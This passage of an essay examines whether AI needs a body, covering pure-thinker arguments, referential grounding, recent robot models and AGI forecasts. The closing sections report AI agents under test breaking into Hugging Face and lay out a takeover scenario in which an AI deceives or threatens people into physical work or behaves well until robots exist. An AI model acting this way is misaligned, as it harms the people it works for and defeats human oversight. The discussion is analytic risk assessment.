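The idea has a long history. In the eleventh century, Avicenna described a man created in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, who feels nothing but knows that he exists. Even Aristotle and Aquinas, who tied human thought to the senses, held that angels could think without them. Chalmers asks the reader to imagine an AI system with no inputs that begins with arithmetic, judges that one plus one is two, and eventually proves that there are infinitely many primes. This seems conceivable, and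 he relies on the principle that what seems conceivable is possible unless something defeats the inference. The inference would fail if, for example, all thinking turned out to have a hidden essence that involves sensing, much as water turned out to be H₂O.

He considers five theories that might provide a defeater:

- **Concept empiricism.** Concepts consist partly of sensory representations. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and the psychological evidence favours non-sensory representations in mathematics.
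- **Externalism.** Thoughts depend partly on relations to the environment. Thinking about water may require some connection to water, but nothing similar seems to hold for two plus two.
- **The extended mind.** Thinking takes place partly in tools such as notebooks. Chalmers helped to devise this theory, and his argument for it assumes that some thinking happens without tools.
- **The embodied mind.** Thinking consists partly of processes that involve the body.
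- **The enactive mind.** Thinking consists partly of processes that involve movement. Arithmetic may require mental action, he says, but it is hard to see why it would require bodily action.

He finds each theory plausible for some thoughts, but only a theory that holds for all thoughts would rule out a pure thinker.

Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud", and would not know how to ride a bicycle. It also could not think about Barack Obama, because nothing would connect it to him. Adding language removes some of these limits. A being that reads enough about Obama can think about him, just as people think about historical figures they never met, because the name connects it to him through other speakers. A camera might then supply the full concept of red, but only if the system has sensory experience.

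Chalmers calls his arguments "far from conclusive". Many philosophers doubt that conceivability is a good guide to possibility, and he sets aside the argument that thought requires biology, so he leaves that claim unrefuted. A critic can also accept that pure thinkers are possible and deny that LLMs are among them. Bender and Koller's claim is about learning from text, so the possibility of a mind that acquired its concepts in some other way does not refute it. Chalmers does address part of their case when he argues that words can connect a reader to things the reader has never perceived.

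### Reference without a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, develop this last idea into a theory of how a text-only model could refer to things. They extend Harnad's question about how symbols get their meaning to the vectors inside a neural network. They distinguish five kinds of grounding, in which a representation is linked to sensory or motor representations, to other words, to the usage of other speakers, to a body of knowledge, or to the thing itself. They argue that only the last, which they call referential grounding, solves Harnad's problem. By this measure, PaLM-E's stated aim of linking words to percepts falls short, because a percept is another internal state whose connection to a block on the table still has to be explained.

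Coelho Mollo and Millière restate their answer in a post about the final version of the paper, which appeared in 2026. They explain that an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about the thing, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it because it carries that information. They think LLMs can meet both conditions. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. Fine-tuning a chatbot to give accurate answers keeps internal states that help it get the facts right. More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text is sometimes enough. Networks trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the position on the board.

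On this theory, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A language model "bolted onto a robotic body" to turn requests into commands gains no new power to refer just because another part of the system moves. SayCan fits this description, so Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with Shanahan that the robot does little for its language model, although they think more highly of the model itself. They find recent vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, more interesting because training selects some of the models' internal states for helping to choose actions that bring about a certain result. RT-2 is an early model of this type, but it learned to copy human demonstrators, so its training selected for success only indirectly.

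Critics have questioned whether these conditions are strong enough. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader, commented under the post that engineers also choose the internal states of a simple feedback controller, such as a temperature regulator, because those states guide successful behaviour. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem is unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's internal states can be about things, and leave open whether the model understands anything. A critic could accept their theory and still deny that LLMs understand language, but would need a reason other than a lack of connection to the world.

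## Whether AGI timelines and AI risk depend on robots

Machines could do a great deal of good or harm without understanding anything, so forecasts of AI depend more on what machines can do than on what they understand. Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. If that includes cooking, building and repairing things, AGI requires good robots. RT-2 learned no new motions from the web, so it was not evidence that such robots would arrive soon.

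### Robots since RT-2

Later systems have partly overcome this limit. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. Danny Driess, PaLM-E's first author, is a co-author. The model has about 5 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as the largest RT-2, but its training data are far more varied. They include demonstrations on many kinds of robot, videos of people doing chores, web data, and recordings of robots doing tasks badly. Labels give each recording's speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. An operator then asks for quality 5 and no mistakes, so the model can learn from clumsy attempts without imitating them. A second network can generate an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which helps with things that are hard to put into words, such as the look of a well-folded shirt.

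Ai and colleagues gave the robot 14 sequences of instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. It followed far more of them than the company's earlier models did. Across their experiments, success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar ones.

In the most impressive test, the model folded a shirt with a large two-armed robot for which the team had collected no laundry data, succeeding 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators, who controlled the same robot remotely and had never folded a shirt with it before, succeeded 80.6% of the time. Human demonstrators had tilted a smaller robot's gripper to pick up the cloth, but on the larger robot the model gripped it from straight above, which suited the longer arms. RT-2 did nothing like this. Ai and colleagues admit, though, that with so much data they can't be sure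 which tasks are really new. The robot also needed help with long unfamiliar jobs. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer on a single command, but it could when a person talked it through each step. The team then trained a planner on such instructions to replace the person.

Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, ran a test closer to what a buyer would care about. It rented 30 homes around San Francisco and had its Helix 2.5 model tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robots completed 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model not trained on Figure's dataset of human behaviour (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026). 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) gives the count as 237 of 420. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying test, and a trial failed if a person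 had to step in for safety. The homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot, but Figure had trained it on the three chores elsewhere.

Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a vision-language model, as RT-2 did. Helix 2.5 started from random parameters and learned first from the human-behaviour data alone, so the rise from 9% to 56% did not come from a pretrained language model. Browning and LeCun could cite this as support for their view, since records of what people do seem to have supplied what text leaves out. But the experiment did not test a version that started from web text and images. In the nearest comparison, Helix 2.5 used half as much task data as Helix 02 and succeeded as often in unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had at a single site where it had trained.

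Google's newer robots are better at handling objects, which RT-2 did badly. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable vision-language-action model. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that, compared with an earlier model on single tasks, success rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. In a pilot on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid sorted metal brackets with 96% success, though 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose how many trials it ran.

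### Wrong objects and missed grasps

All these figures come from the companies that built the models. University researchers have found such models more brittle. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, took tasks that several models had learned in a simulator and changed one thing at a time, such as the object to pick up, where to put it or the surrounding scene. Most changes only recombined things the models had already seen. π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, succeeded on 94% of attempts at the original tasks and 39% at the changed ones. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 fell from 94.6% to 13% and never succeeded when the scene was changed.

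The arm typically went to the wrong object or place and replayed a movement from training. It could often finish the job once a separate program had guided it to the right object. This is a problem for the reply to the meaning claim, because the robots' main advantage over Bender and Koller's octopus was that they could find the thing a speaker names. A robot that has always carried a bowl to a plate may seem to know the word "plate", but it may still go to the plate when told to put the bowl on the stove. *APT* (2026) describes a similar weakness on a real robot, where π0.5 sometimes grasped the wrong object when the intended one was unfamiliar. π0.7 is less tied to its training data. When its developers told it to put dishes in the rubbish and rubbish in the tub for dishes, the reverse of what it was trained on, it did much better than its predecessors.

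Robots are also bad at correcting mistakes. In *Spotter*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped two models in a simulator just after a failed grasp and gave them three more attempts. The models corrected fewer than one failure in ten, and telling π0.5 in words what had gone wrong hardly helped. Supervision by an off-the-shelf vision-language model, which reviewed the recent history, took over the arm when it confirmed an error, and then handed back control, worked better. On a real robot, this raised π0.5's success rate from 53% to 83%. Shanahan wanted a system that could check its words against the world, and here a model that wasn't trained to control a robot does most of the checking.

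### The shortage of data and the lack of touch

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robotics has a data gap of 100,000 years. That is roughly how long a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model, and nobody has that much robot data. He recommends using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, so that they can gather data while they work.

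Several companies and research teams are instead collecting data from people. *RDT2* presents a model trained on more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations that people recorded with a hand-held device, or a little over a year of continuous data. Dyna Robotics (2026) reports using over a million hours of video filmed from a person's own viewpoint, about 170 years of waking life. Figure's dataset grows by about 35 minutes every second, according to 腾讯科技, or 2,100 years of recording per year. At that rate, Figure would need almost half a century to reach Goldberg's number. This estimate is crude, because an hour of video and an hour of reading hold different information, and Figure will presumably try to collect faster. Still, it suggests that money and time could close the gap.

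Quantity alone may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues blame a lack of variety in robot data, and an experiment with π0.7 supports this. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, the model did much worse on new tasks than when they removed a random fifth. Physical Intelligence now lets customers upload data from their own robots and adapt its models to them (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). This should add variety, but it also supports part of Goldberg's point, because a model that worked everywhere wouldn't need the customer's data.

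Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that videos of people's hands are the wrong kind of data, because human dexterity depends on touch, which video does not record. A person with numb fingertips, for example, struggles to light a match. One reply is to give robots touch, and Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes fingertip sensors that feed the robot's controller. These sensors help while the robot is working, but they can't add touch data to a video of a person, so the robot must learn to use its fingertips from other data.

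Another reply is that robots may need less touch than Brooks thinks. π0.7 receives only camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and it folded shirts about as well as skilled people operating the same robot by remote control. Those people probably felt very little of the cloth, however, and they would have done far better with their bare hands. Brooks can therefore be right about human dexterity even if robots without it become good enough for a lot of paid work.

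### Intellectual work without a body

Models that have never moved a physical object have done work that very few people can do. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that in October 2026 its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. In more ordinary research, OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents completed, unaided, 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

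If proving a theorem of that difficulty takes intelligence, then intelligence does not require a body. The proof is weaker evidence about whether intelligence requires senses, because current models generally train on images as well as text. Chemero can still say that the models don't care whether the theorem is true, and Harnad can still say that their words are grounded only through the people who wrote the training data. But critics can no longer use the lack of a body to predict that a system will be poor at abstract reasoning.

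Skill at reasoning does not automatically bring physical judgement. Models from 2026 could settle old problems in geometry but could barely tell which way of reaching for an object would work. Li and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from that year, images of a robot that had just missed a grasp and asked it to rank possible next attempts. It ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The test was hard because the attempts differed only slightly and the model could not see what had happened earlier. When it could, it was a useful supervisor.

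### Two definitions of AGI

Whether AGI is close depends heavily on whether the term covers physical work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the ability to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves unclear whether plumbing and nursing count. Forecasters who count only work done at a computer can ignore most of the robot results.

The forecasting site Metaculus has a question for each idea. Both questions require a single system to meet every condition, so a collection of specialised programs would not qualify.

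| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner silver prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, and judges trying to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Sentences with ambiguous pronouns; school-leaver mathematics | Exam questions in many subjects; programming problems of job-interview difficulty |
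| Other tasks | Exploring the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited play | Assembling a detailed model car from written instructions |

The second question is harder than the first in ways besides robotics, so the gap between the two forecasts is not simply the time that robotics will take, though some people read it that way. Its Turing test is much longer, for example, and a system could build the car and still fail that test. The exam and programming conditions no longer look demanding in 2026, so the car and the Turing test are probably the main obstacles left.

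Suppose the car takes 100 steps and a robot completes each with the 96% success rate of the Mercedes pilot. If the robot can't repair its errors, it will finish the car about 2% of the time (0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.017). If it can repair nine errors out of ten, each step becomes 99.6% reliable and it will finish about 67% of the time. The ability to repair errors, which Li and colleagues found to be very weak in robot models, may therefore matter more to this forecast than another gain in basic skill.

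The two dates also affect each other. AI that can do research could help design better robots and training methods, and some of the training doesn't have to happen in real time. Figure trained the lowest layer of Helix 02's control system entirely in simulation, with more than 200,000 environments running in parallel. Building motors and factories and running trials in real kitchens will still take time. It seems reasonable to expect AGI for computer work before AGI that includes physical work, and to expect a shorter delay the more useful AI becomes to engineers.

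### Harm with and without robots

SayCan multiplied a score for a skill's usefulness by the probability that the skill would succeed. Marcus pointed out that neither number measures safety. Putting a cat in the dishwasher may be quite feasible, whether the user asks for it directly or says "put it in the dishwasher" and the language model takes "it" to mean the cat. In a system built like SayCan, a cat that sat still would raise the estimated chance of success. SayCan's short list of skills limited what it could do wrong, but later models accept much more open-ended instructions.

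Google now tests for part of this problem. Its ASIMOV-Jailbreak benchmark contains hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. The 99.5% score is not for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moves the arms. The benchmark also tests deliberate attempts to trick the robot, whereas in Marcus's second case the robot misunderstands an honest user.

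Unlike a robot, software can do damage at a distance. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that hundreds of agents had taken part. The agents needed computer access and coding skill, and a robot arm would not have helped them. Because computers also help run hospitals, factories and power grids, an attack of this kind can have physical effects without a robot.

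Robots seem to matter more if the fear is that AI will replace people entirely. An AI system that got rid of its human operators would still need electricity, replacement chips and cooling repairs. Unless robots could mine, build and repair, it would soon stop running. Similarly, if AI can design a factory in an afternoon but people still have to build it, the speed of construction limits how fast industry can grow.

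The usual reply is that an AI system could get people to do physical work for it by paying, persuading, deceiving or threatening them, much as a dictator rules through other people. It could also behave well until companies had built the robots it needed, which they have commercial reasons to do anyway. The reply is weaker for economic growth. AI could direct existing workers more efficiently and guide novices through skilled jobs, but the number of workers rises slowly, so very fast growth could not last long without machines that build more machines.

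Relying on people would also make a takeover harder to keep secret and to sustain, because helpers can refuse, talk to the police or switch things off. Robots that could do the same jobs would remove that protection.
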